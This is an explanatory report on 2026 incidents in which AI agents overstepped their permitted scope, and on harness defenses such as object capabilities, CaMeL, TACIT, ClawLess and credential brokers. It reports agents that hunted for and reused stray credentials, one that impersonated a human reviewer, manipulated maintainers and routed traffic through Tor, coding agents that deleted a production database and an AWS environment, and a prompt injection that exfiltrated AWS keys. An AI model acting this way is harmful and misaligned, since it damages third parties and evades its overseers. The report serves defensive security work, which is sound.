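The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. Irregular reports a rate of less than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Neither of these low rates is a good measure of how likely an agent is to misuse an open connection.

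The 141,006 runs are all those in which Anthropic believed at the time that Claude could have obtained internet access. In most of them, the model presumably had a working target and no reason to look elsewhere. In three of the four incidents, the target had disappeared or the model had failed to get what it needed from it. Irregular likewise notes that the incidents usually came late, often after hundreds of turns. A fairer rate would count only runs in which the model was stuck and a way out existed, but nobody has published that number. The count was also incomplete, because the first search missed the January incident.

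Anthropic later built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of these, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate may not reflect how they would behave in a real one. Still, the gap between 80% and one in 23,500 shows how much the result depends on the situation. A designer who treated the lower figure as the chance of misuse would badly underestimate the risk when a task can't be solved within its permitted scope.

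### Accounts that agents made for themselves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, deliberately left the internet connected so that its agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks in late July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

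That leaves nine runs with unsanctioned actions out of the 43 that used Mythos 5, or about one in five. Like Anthropic's figure, this rate doesn't generalize to other settings. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope, although some agents also overstepped when they had the instructions they needed. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind.

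AISI ran the agents in virtual machines, and none of them tried or needed to break out. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent created a GitHub account, proposed the change, and created a second account that posed as a human reviewer endorsing it. It also sent targeted emails to manipulate people into accepting the code.

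The agent created these accounts itself, so AISI could not have prevented this part of the attack by hiding secrets. Only limits on the agent's network traffic or better checks by GitHub could have stopped it.

The accounts did have limited scope. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project, but only its maintainers can accept one. A maintainer refused the agent's change, so the permission system worked, but the agent responded by targeting that maintainer. AISI notes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

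According to OpenAI, the one credential GPT-5.6 Sol found and reused was a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. The model used it to check whether a system inside the exercise was contacting GitHub. It also registered accounts with outside companies, including a tunneling service (which makes a server on a private network reachable from the internet), and used a tunnel to expose a server in its own test environment. The server held attack code aimed at the exercise, but the setup did not work.

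AISI reports that one agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and that later agents found and used them. GitHub thus served the same purpose as the message board that OpenAI's agents had used. An account that one agent registers can therefore become a credential that later agents find and use.

AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the activity began, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. AISI shut everything down within about an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so an agent that used only ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

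Willison was surprised that AISI ran the agents without any network sandboxing, but he found the attacks themselves "entirely unsurprising" because the developers' filters were also off. AISI largely accepts the point about sandboxing. It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber tests, where it will have to justify internet access each time. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has also scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior.

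### Whether instructions would have been enough

Anthropic points out that its prompt did not say which systems were in scope. AISI points out that its prompt did not explain how the agents could use the internet, although according to OpenAI it did define the scope and named several systems as out of scope. Adding a sentence to a prompt is far easier than rebuilding a network, so it is worth knowing how well this works.

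Anthropic tested whether warnings would stop the models by editing the incident records and letting the models continue from there. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of cases when a reminder to stay within the named systems came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Opus 4.7 responded better. A notice on the company's own system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model engaged with the real site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

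Clear instructions evidently help, and leaving them out was a mistake. But each incident involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a reminder can lose more than half its effect in three turns, an instruction at the start of such a long session is not a reliable way to keep an agent away from a password.

### What the missing safeguards change

All the laboratory tests ran with some safeguards off, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. Anthropic had removed the classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests) and the monitoring that normally accompany its public models, though the models kept their safety training. AISI ran its tests with the developers' cyber classifiers disabled, and OpenAI says its tests at Irregular used reduced safeguards.

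Some of these safeguards would probably have stopped the incidents. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The filter that checks autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

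Models also run without classifiers outside laboratories. iTnews reports that Anthropic provides Mythos 5 without Fable 5's classifiers to customers it invites to use the model for defensive security work. Those customers need their own limits on credentials and networks more than most customers do.

### PocketOS and the token for managing domains

The models in these tests had instructions to attack something. Coding agents with excessive permissions have also done damage when their users had not asked for an attack.

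In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, described how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database. By his account, the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task and looked for a way around it. It found a token for the company's hosting provider, Railway, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete stored data, and the agent used it to do so.

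PocketOS intended the token for domains, but the token contained nothing that Railway's servers could use to limit it to that purpose. It was in an ordinary file, perhaps because the developers considered it a minor credential. If the token had been limited to domains, the agent could not have used it to harm the database.

This is one party's account, and Crane had reason to be angry with the companies involved. But the incident required only a blocked task, a readable file and a valid token, not a malicious or unusually capable agent.

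### The AWS outage and a dispute over blame

In the other case, the agent used permissions it already had rather than a credential it found. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Kiro had the same permissions as an engineer.

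Amazon publicly disputed the story. It said the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It called the event very limited, affecting one service in one region, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells, and the newspaper relied on unnamed employees. Their disagreement matters less for harness design, because both accounts involve permissions that were too broad for the job. If Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, narrowing the permissions is still the sensible remedy, since it would protect against both the agent and the person.

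The AWS case is also the clearest example of ambient authority among these incidents. The agent was acting with permissions its operator had given it, so searching the environment for stray keys would have found nothing.

### The cases compared

The table counts a boundary as broken only if an agent defeated the isolation around it, and none of these agents did. All of the laboratory cases still count as escapes because the agents acted on outside systems.

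| Case | Origin of the credential | Network state | Boundary broken? | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Way in not specified; took further credentials from the company's systems | Open by mistake, directly from the agent's machine | No | Classifiers and monitoring off |
| Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Found in the exercise; accounts it registered; leaked by a vendor's scanner | Open by mistake, reached with found credentials | No | Classifiers and monitoring off |
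| Anthropic's research model | Exposed debug page; tokens and passwords for outside systems | Open by mistake, through the target machines | No | Classifiers and monitoring off |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Password in a file on a third party's machine | Open by mistake, by the same route as the research model | No | Classifiers and monitoring off |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Found during the attack; Irregular mentions publicly posted credentials | Open by mistake | No | Reduced |
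| AISI's test | Accounts the agents registered; one token another agent had left public | Open on purpose | No, the virtual machines held | Cyber classifiers off |
| PocketOS | Hosting token in an unrelated file | Hosting provider reachable in normal use | No | Ordinary commercial product |
| AWS | An engineer's permissions, given to the agent | Internal systems reachable in normal use | No | Ordinary commercial product |

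## Granting access by reference: object capabilities

In most of the incidents above, a server granted access based on the account that sent a request or a secret string included with it. With object capabilities, a program can instead use a file, a database or another program only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it.

*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, traces the model to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Several research operating systems and programming languages follow it, but mainstream operating systems kept access lists, which record who may use each file. In 2025 and 2026, research groups began adapting capabilities to AI agents.

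### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The standard example, described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), is a compiler used in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the compiler made the request to open it. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

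Hardy could not blame any one line of code, because the compiler had been correct until somebody gave it permission for the whole directory. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name would have helped only briefly, because the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare let the compiler specify whether it was using its own permission or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two choices. The rules for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s when Hardy last wrote them down.

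A confused deputy is a program that holds permissions from two sources and cannot keep them apart. A coding agent is similar because it works with the developer's permissions but also reads bug reports, web pages and other people's code. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) describes an agent connected to tools for files, databases, email and shell commands. An instruction hidden in an email can make the agent run a shell command, because the agent can use any tool for any purpose.

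Hardy's solution was to give the compiler references to files instead of file names. The compiler would hold a reference to the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The user could not pass in the billing file because they would have no reference to it.

Capabilities do not stop every confused deputy attack. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proved that they stop an attacker from explicitly handing the deputy something the attacker may not use, but not from influencing the deputy indirectly. The paper identified restrictions under which capabilities would stop all such attacks, but these made its programming language useless for almost any practical purpose. Prompt injection is often an indirect attack, in which a hidden instruction changes what the agent does with the access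 it already has. Semgrep's promise of "no confused deputies" is therefore too strong.

### Access lists and references compared

Access lists and capabilities differ in more than how they store permissions, although textbooks often present them as two ways of storing the same table. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each file. An access list is one column, kept with the file. A capability system stores the rows, so each program keeps its own references.

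Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. The table omits how permissions change and how a program specifies which file it means. With an access list, the program supplies a name and the system separately looks up who is calling, so the Tymshare user could name a file he could not open. A capability both identifies the file and permits its use.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands. To copy a file, a user can type `cp notes.txt copy.txt`. The `cp` program receives two names as text, and since the user might name any file, it needs access to all of the user's files. With `cat < notes.txt > copy.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`. On today's systems `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, but it doesn't need that authority to copy the file. The harness on the developer's laptop works like `cp` because the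 model writes a path as text and a tool opens the file with all of her access.

Access lists also tend to be coarse. An administrator has to keep them up to date, which is manageable only if the callers change slowly, so in practice the lists name user accounts. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated individual running programs as separate callers. Workload identity, which Hugging Face extended after the July intrusion, is an improvement. But a list that names a program has to permit everything the program may ever need, whereas a reference can give the program only the access it needs for a single job.

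Rajani and colleagues showed formally that access control and capabilities differ. In their model, access control lets a program hold a reference it is not allowed to write through, but blocks any attempt to write through it. Their capability rules prevent the program from obtaining the reference.

### How a program obtains a reference

In the model that Miller and Shapiro describe, a program can obtain a reference in only three ways:

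- **Creation:** A program that creates an object receives the only reference to it.
- **Endowment:** The creator can give the new object some of the references it already holds.
- **Introduction:** A program can send a reference in a message, but only if it holds references to both the recipient and the thing it is sending.

A program cannot obtain a reference by guessing an address or looking up a name. For the developer's failing test, the harness would start the agent with references to the shop's code folder and the test runner. If the test turned out to need a database, the harness could send a reference to that too. The SSH key would be on the same disk, but the agent could not open it.

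These rules make it easier to limit what an agent can reach than it is with passwords. A designer can draw every object as a point and every reference as a line. If no path connects the agent to the SSH key, no sequence of messages between the objects can create one. Miller and Shapiro note that this kind of analysis can reliably rule out access, but otherwise shows only that access might be possible.

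Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do to objects directly, from authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. OpenAI's agents, for example, had permission only to use the package service, but flaws in that service gave them the authority to contact the internet. Replacing their credential with a reference to the same service would not have fixed this. The drawing shows what an agent can obtain from objects that behave as designed, but a bug in one of them can give the agent more.

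### Lending a weaker or revocable reference

A plain reference gives full and permanent use of an object. To grant less, a programmer wraps the object in another one that passes on only some requests, which is called attenuation. A similar wrapper can make the access temporary:

```
function read_only(folder):
    return object with
        read(name): return folder.read(name)

function revocable(target):
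    forwarder = object that passes every request to target
    revoker = object with
        revoke(): target = nothing
    return forwarder, revoker

lent, off_switch = revocable(read_only(shop_folder))
start agent with lent
```

The agent can read files through `lent` but cannot change them, because the wrapper has no write operation. The harness keeps `off_switch`, and when it calls `off_switch.revoke()`, the forwarder loses its target and `lent` stops working. If the agent has shared `lent` with a helper program, the helper loses access at the same moment, because both go through the same forwarder. Hugging Face, by contrast, had to replace keys across its systems, because copies of them could have been anywhere.

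Redell described this method in 1974, and Miller and colleagues use it to answer the common objection that capabilities cannot be revoked. After revocation, the agent still holds its reference to the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer passes requests to the object. The method fails if the object behind the forwarder hands out a direct reference to itself, and it cannot make an agent forget data it has already read.

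Wrappers also make auditing harder. After an incident, a security officer will want to know who had access to the folder. A list of direct permissions shows the wrapper but not the agent using it, so the officer also has to understand the wrapper's code.

### Why a copied string works on the web

In a pure object-capability system, a string of characters gives no access. Miller and Shapiro class numbers, text and private keys as data, which a program may have whenever it can read or work out the value. They write, "Data provides only information, not access." If an agent could reach a database only by reference, a password from a settings file would not help it get in, because no operation turns a string into a reference.

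On the web, however, a server receives only bytes from a distant program and can't check which references the program holds, so most services accept passwords and bearer tokens. An agent that sends one doesn't break the object-capability rules, because it is using a reference it holds, the one to the network. But a reference to the whole internet in effect gives the agent access to every account whose password it might find.

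Miller and colleagues call this arrangement "capabilities as keys", in which anyone who has a key can copy it and give the copy to anyone else. They concede that two standard criticisms of capabilities are correct for such a system, since nobody can confine a key or build a revocable forwarder for it. An issuer on the web can usually cancel a token, but only for all holders at once. Bearer tokens are weaker still because they can be stolen, a risk that the analogy excludes.

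In 1984, Boebert argued that pure capability systems could not confine programs because permissions can be copied. A program with low security clearance could write its own permission into shared memory as if it were data, and a program with high clearance could read it there and use it to leak secrets downwards. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if the system can't distinguish capabilities from data. KeyKOS, an operating system built at Hardy's company, keeps the two separate, so programs cannot pass capabilities through a channel that carries only data.

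The message board where OpenAI's agents shared tokens worked much like Boebert's shared memory. If the services had required references instead of tokens, the agents could still have exchanged advice on the board, but they could not have used it to share access.

A harness designer can use object capabilities for everything inside the harness, but has to keep any credential that works outside it, such as a publishing token, away from the agent. The designer can write an object that holds the token and offers a single operation, `publish(package)`, and give the agent a reference to that object.

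### Confinement and covert channels

An agent that can't obtain new access may still pass on what it already knows, so confining it means preventing both. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program written by somebody else and wants to prevent it from sending the data to the program's owner. Isolating the program from all others would be enough, but this is impractical because it needs the operating system to run. Lampson's more workable rule is that any program it calls must be either trusted or confined as well.

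Lampson sorted leaks into three groups. A program can leave data in storage that its owner reads later, such as a temporary file. It can use a legitimate channel, for example by hiding information in the bill for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, an effect that was never intended to carry information. For example, a program that alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use changes the speed of the machine, and another program can read those changes as ones and zeros.

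Object capabilities can close off storage and messages as ways to leak data, but Miller and Shapiro explicitly leave covert channels aside. For those, Lampson suggested disguising the program's observable effects, such as by slowing it down or adding meaningless disk activity, or else accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. Rate limits protect a large database much better than a credential. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in just over four minutes, and whoever receives it can use it immediately. An object capability cannot leak this way because a program cannot send it as bits.

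A designer should probably close off ordinary channels, such as GitHub and public short links, before worrying about disk activity, because the agents in the 2026 incidents did not need a channel that subtle.

### CaMeL and data that carries labels

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a defense against prompt injection. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL uses one model to plan the task and another to extract information from data. A separate program, the interpreter, coordinates the two models. The plan is a program written in a restricted form of Python.

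According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the interpreter labels data by origin and checks those labels against a policy whenever the plan calls a tool. A policy could let an agent email a report to its user, for example, but not to an address that came from a web page. Although CaMeL's developers call this a capability system, its labels restrict what may happen to a piece of data, whereas an object capability gives a program access to something. Rajani and colleagues proved that tracking where data came from can prevent confused-deputy attacks with fewer restrictions than capabilities need, so labels suit that problem.

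CaMeL mainly addresses the threat of text planted by an outsider. Its checks would also restrict a planning model that misbehaved, but only where someone had written a policy against the action. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents describe agents that went looking for credentials without any hidden instruction, so those incidents are mostly cases of the model itself misbehaving.

The checks also work only if values keep their labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that Python features such as exceptions and code that inspects itself make it hard to guarantee where information flows, and recommends a purpose-built language instead. Odersky and colleagues point out that a label disappears once its value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. A model that found a password could then repeat it in a later request without its label.

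### Tracked capabilities in Scala

In TACIT, a system built by Odersky and colleagues, the model writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools directly. A compiler checks each program before it runs. The program can access files, the network and other software only through a library that provides capabilities, and the compiler tracks which capabilities each function can use. If a function writes to a file `f`, its type (the compiler's description of it) includes `f`. A function that can use no capabilities is "pure", meaning it can compute a result but cannot write to a file or send anything.

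TACIT uses object capabilities to protect secrets. When an agent reads a file from a directory the operator marked as classified, the library returns the content in a sealed wrapper. The agent can apply a function to the content only if the compiler accepts the function as pure, and the result stays sealed. If the agent prints the result, it sees asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. A trusted local model can summarize the content, and the summary is sealed too. Access to ordinary files lasts for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep it longer.

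TACIT also assumes that the agent's model may be an attacker, unlike most defenses against prompt injection. Odersky and colleagues tested it on a software project with a folder of API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them.

| Model | Trials | Leaks with sealing | Leaks without sealing |
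|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 | 0 | 11 |

Eight of MiniMax's eleven leaks came from the direct requests. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, TACIT blocked all but one of the injections and completed a share of tasks broadly similar to CaMeL's.

The perfect score is weaker evidence that TACIT can contain a hostile model than that it can resist injected text. The test used ordinary models responding to hostile requests, whereas a determined attacker would look for flaws in the compiler or the library. The better argument for TACIT is that, if its software is correct, no program the compiler accepts can openly send sealed data to an unauthorized recipient. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted language agents write in needs a further argument.

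Writing Scala did not make the agents noticeably worse at their work. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. MiniMax M2.5 solved 125 of 300 software repair tasks with Scala and 130 without it. Between 0.3% and 8% of the customer-service programs needed another attempt, depending on the model and the type of task.

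Sealing protects only the files that somebody thought to mark. If a file like the one with PocketOS's hosting token were in an unmarked folder the agent could read, TACIT would return the token as plain text. To use it, the agent would still need a network capability that listed the hosting company. This requirement would stop an agent whose task involved only local code, but not one that had to deploy the site.

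*LACUNA* (2026) uses the same type system for programs with gaps that an agent fills in. The agent's code can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program, so programmers can control an agent's access by choosing where to leave the gap.

### ClawLess and the malicious agent

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the harshest assumptions of these designs, that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and "will eventually be lured to become malicious". The system is meant to work with any agent, whatever language it uses. It intercepts system calls and checks them against a policy. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. A solver (a program that checks logical formulas) confirms beforehand that the configuration follows the operator's rules.

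ClawLess can change an agent's permissions based on what the agent has done. For example, an agent may start with access to both a sensitive file and a network connection, but permanently lose the connection once it reads the file. A fixed policy would have to withhold one of them from the start. The rule would also stop an agent from reading a password in a file and then using it over the network, if the operator had listed that file as sensitive.

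Another permission, called "Visible", lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it, so it could ask to use a deployment key it has never seen. Lu and colleagues do not describe the component that would add the key to the agent's request, and without it the agent cannot use the key.

ClawLess uses a policy that sets out what the agent, its monitor and a sandbox for downloaded scripts may do to each file or connection. This is much like the table behind access lists, so ClawLess is not strictly an object-capability system. It addresses both injected instructions and a misbehaving model, but Lu and colleagues report no experiments. The formal verification covers the policy, not whether the monitor would enforce it against a capable attacker.

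### What these designs still depend on

All three systems rely on software that the agent must not be able to subvert. Lu and colleagues assume that their monitor and hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they admit that no such software or hardware exists in practice. TACIT relies on the Scala compiler, the library, the local model and the software that runs the programs. Its reusable library code is only about 1,000 lines, but the compiler is far larger.

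This is a serious weakness, given how quickly OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws. Developers can reduce it by keeping the trusted part small, and they have proved some small operating-system kernels correct. Odersky and colleagues recommend running TACIT inside an ordinary sandbox for sensitive work, so that a flaw in its runtime does not immediately expose the whole machine.

Someone also has to decide which references to grant. An operator who gives an agent a reference to the entire disk gains almost nothing from capabilities. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) argues that the least authority a program needs becomes clear only when someone makes a request. With the `cat` command, for example, the user grants access to two files by naming them. This approach suits a request to summarize particular contracts. It works less well for debugging a failing test with an unknown cause, because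 the agent will have to ask for more access as it works. Odersky and colleagues note that people who see too many approval prompts tend to ignore them.

A general-purpose shell can undo much of the benefit by bringing back ambient authority. TACIT's compiler can't check what an outside command does once it starts, so Odersky and colleagues advise permitting only specific safe commands, such as `git diff` and `sbt`. But `sbt` is a Scala build tool whose build files are themselves programs, so an agent that can edit them and run `sbt` can run code that TACIT never checks. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes "suffered more from the combined disadvantages than benefitted from the combined advantages".

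Existing web services cause a similar problem. A wrapper may let an agent read only one code repository, but if the token inside it is valid for the whole account, an agent that obtains the token can bypass the wrapper. Semgrep proposes that agents request a separate token for each task, such as one that permits reading a single quarter's reports for five minutes. The proposal is untested, and services would have to support it. Agents could still be able to copy the tokens, but each copy would permit much less.

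Until services change, a harness has to hold some powerful credentials on the agent's behalf. In a pure object-capability language, a wrapper can hold a token safely even alongside hostile code, because the language prevents other programs from reading the wrapper's contents. An ordinary sandbox usually offers no such protection between programs running under the same account, so the wrapper needs to run, and keep its token, outside the sandbox.

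## Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

A credential broker is a trusted service outside the sandbox that holds the real secrets and adds them to the requests it approves. The agent gets a placeholder, a string that stands in for a key but is useless by itself. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker for agents on a developer's own computer, and Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes one for agents in the cloud. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, runs another for its customers. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) argues that a person debugging a new connection may need to read the key, but an agent usually needs only "the effect of the credential".

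### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent on the developer's laptop has fixed the failing test and needs to open a pull request on GitHub. The developer has stored her GitHub token with the broker and approved it for `api.github.com`. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that would normally hold the token holds a placeholder.

1. The agent's GitHub program reads the placeholder and puts it in the request's Authorization header, as it would a real token.
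2. The request goes to the broker, because the sandbox has no other way out. LangChain enforces this in the network itself, since some programs ignore the settings that tell them to use a proxy.
3. The broker compares the destination with its rules. Some brokers also check the path and the method, such as GET for reading or POST for creating something.
4. If a rule matches, the broker fetches the real token and writes it into the header in place of the placeholder.
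5. The broker forwards the request to GitHub and returns the reply. Some brokers first mask any copy of the token in the reply.

GitHub receives an ordinary request from the developer's account. If the agent posts the placeholder on a message board, nobody can use it to log in to GitHub.

Requests that match no credential also need a rule. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, the proxy for Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack channels, forwards such requests without a credential if they are going to a permitted host and blocks the rest.

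The harness also needs a key for the model. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents whose model key sits in a separate proxy container. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a broker for other companies' keys, but one OpenAI key remains readable inside the sandbox. That key can only connect an environment to OpenAI's service, so a thief could do little with it.

### Keys in environment variables and files

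Without a broker, the key usually goes in an environment variable or a file, where any program the agent writes or downloads can probably read it. *Agent Authenticator* describes keys stored this way as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". The first production secrets that agents took from Hugging Face came from a worker's environment. According to GitHub, an agent that finds such a key can upload it to a website or encode it in a public comment.

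Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 internal exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step asked Claude to read a file of AWS keys and send the contents to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. Because the request came from the user, the model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect. A broker would have helped only if the operator had also put the file out of the agent's reach.

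Encrypted storage is not enough because, as OpenAI points out, a key from a secrets manager is exposed again as soon as the harness places it in the sandbox's environment. A broker avoids this exposure and makes keys easier to replace. In Cloudflare's design, the operator changes a secret in one place and every later request uses the new value.

### Local and remote brokers

Infisical, which makes software for managing secrets, offers both kinds. Its *Local Agent Proxy* describes a broker that starts alongside the agent on the developer's computer, keeps the real secrets in memory, and stops when the agent exits. Because the broker and the agent run on the same machine, an operating-system sandbox has to separate them. The sandbox blocks the agent from the keychain (the system's password store) and from more than a dozen places in the home directory where credentials are usually stored, including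 the SSH and AWS folders. Infisical also drops environment variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN or PASSWORD.

On some Linux computers, Infisical cannot give the agent a private network, so it prints a warning and lets the agent use the computer's network. A program that ignores the proxy settings can then connect to the internet directly. On Windows, Infisical has no sandbox and won't start unless the user explicitly accepts this.

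Infisical recommends running a remote broker on a separate machine in a private network that only the agents' machines can contact. An agent that takes over its own machine would still have to break into the broker's machine to read the keys. But each agent's machine then needs a credential to identify itself to the broker, and an agent that controls its machine could presumably use that credential. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a fleet of healthcare agents with an intermediate arrangement, in which each agent has a broker beside it in a separate container.

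### Matching by host or by operation

The simplest brokers check only which host a request is going to. Docker's built-in GitHub rule adds the token to any request for a short list of GitHub addresses. A request to delete a repository therefore gets the same token as a request to read a file, and the broker will not prevent the deletion if the token permits it.

LangChain's rules can also specify a path, such as the part of GitHub's API that handles repositories. Anthropic lets administrators restrict a credential in Claude Tag to one path prefix or to read-only methods. Cloudflare's customers write a short program that handles each request, so they can add any check they want.

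Rules for individual operations protect much better, but someone has to write them for every service and update them when the service changes. They also work poorly for some services. In a GraphQL interface, for example, all requests typically go to one address and the request body describes the operation, so a rule based on the path cannot separate reads from writes.

Anthropic notes that a host such as `storage.googleapis.com` serves every Google Cloud customer, so a host rule that allows it does not restrict which customer's storage the agent can use. The credential's permissions or the cloud provider must impose that restriction.

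### Opening encrypted traffic

HTTPS encrypts the header that contains the placeholder, so the broker has to decrypt the request before it can replace the placeholder. To do this, the broker presents its own certificate for `api.github.com`, signed by a certificate authority that programs in the sandbox trust. It then opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub.

Anyone who steals a certificate authority's private key could impersonate websites to every program that trusts that authority. Cloudflare therefore creates a separate, temporary authority for each sandbox and keeps its key outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system of the same name that issues an authority valid only for hosts that have a stored secret. By default, the system's broker does not decrypt HTTPS connections to other permitted hosts, which keeps them private but prevents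 the broker from checking what the agent sends there.

On macOS, some programs accept only certificates that the operating system trusts, so Infisical's local broker asks the user once to add its certificate authority to the login keychain. The authority's key stays in a folder that the sandbox blocks access to, but the user's other programs now trust that authority.

Most of these brokers handle only web traffic. Anthropic's proxy for Claude Tag, for example, cannot carry SSH or a database's own protocol. For SSH, Docker lets the sandbox contact the SSH agent on the developer's computer (a helper program, unrelated to AI, that holds keys and signs login requests). Programs in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot copy the key. Infisical blocks this helper because it would let the AI agent log in as the user without reading a key. Blocking it is safer unless the task needs SSH, because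 the helper does not check what a login is for.

### Logins that return fresh tokens

A broker that hides one key from the agent may still pass it another. When a user signs in through OAuth, the service replies with an access token and often a refresh token, which can obtain more access tokens later. If the broker returns that reply unchanged, the agent receives a real credential.

For supported agents, Docker handles the login on the host and gives the sandbox a placeholder. A kit (a package that configures an agent) can turn this protection off with the `passthrough` setting. An August 2026 version of Docker's *Manage credentials* warned that the protection did not cover third-party agents, and that logging in to one inside the sandbox would store the real token there. LangChain's broker can fetch a current token from the customer's own login service whenever it needs one, so the refresh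 token never enters the sandbox. If that service fails, the broker rejects the agent's request.

An agent can also get new credentials without logging in, because many cloud services issue keys, signed links or certificates in response to ordinary requests, much as Hugging Face's cluster issued new tokens to agents that held a node's identity. Anthropic offers Claude Tag administrators an option to block such requests to Google Cloud. The option blocks all requests to dozens of services, including Google's secret store and its Kubernetes service. On other services, it blocks signing requests and methods with names like `generateToken`. It also blocks changes to access policies.

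This is one of the few published controls meant to stop an agent from using one credential to get another. It relies partly on Google naming its methods consistently, and it refuses so many services that some tasks will need an exception. An administrator who needs one of those services has to turn the block off for the whole connection and rely on Google's permissions.

### CapSeal

CapSeal (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) is a research prototype that restricts individual operations more tightly than most of the commercial brokers. The agent first asks the broker for permission to perform a specific operation, rather than sending an ordinary request with a placeholder. For example, it might ask to send a POST request to one path on one host, with a body in a set format. If the policy allows this, the broker returns a handle that expires and has a limited number of uses.

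The agent then submits each request with its handle. The broker checks that the request comes from the same session, does not repeat an earlier one and fits the permission. It adds the secret only after these checks pass, then sends the request and records it in a log designed to reveal tampering. A handle copied to another agent's session does not work, because the broker uses the operating system to identify the calling process.

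For SSH, the broker runs the command itself. The permission specifies the server, the user and the start of the command, and limits the number of arguments and the size of the output. The broker also checks the server's cryptographic identity before it runs anything.

Jin and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate the agent's prompts and tools, make it submit malicious requests, and control outside servers. They trust the broker, and they trust the operating system to keep processes separate. They exclude attackers with root access (full control of the local machine) because such attackers could read the broker's memory. In July, two of OpenAI's agents gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox, so such a broker would need to run on a different machine to contain them.

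The tests compared CapSeal with two setups in which the agent had the secret itself. The delay figures come from a separate comparison with direct requests.

| Measure | Without CapSeal | With CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key appeared in the agent's output | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key appeared in the agent's output | 0% | 0% |
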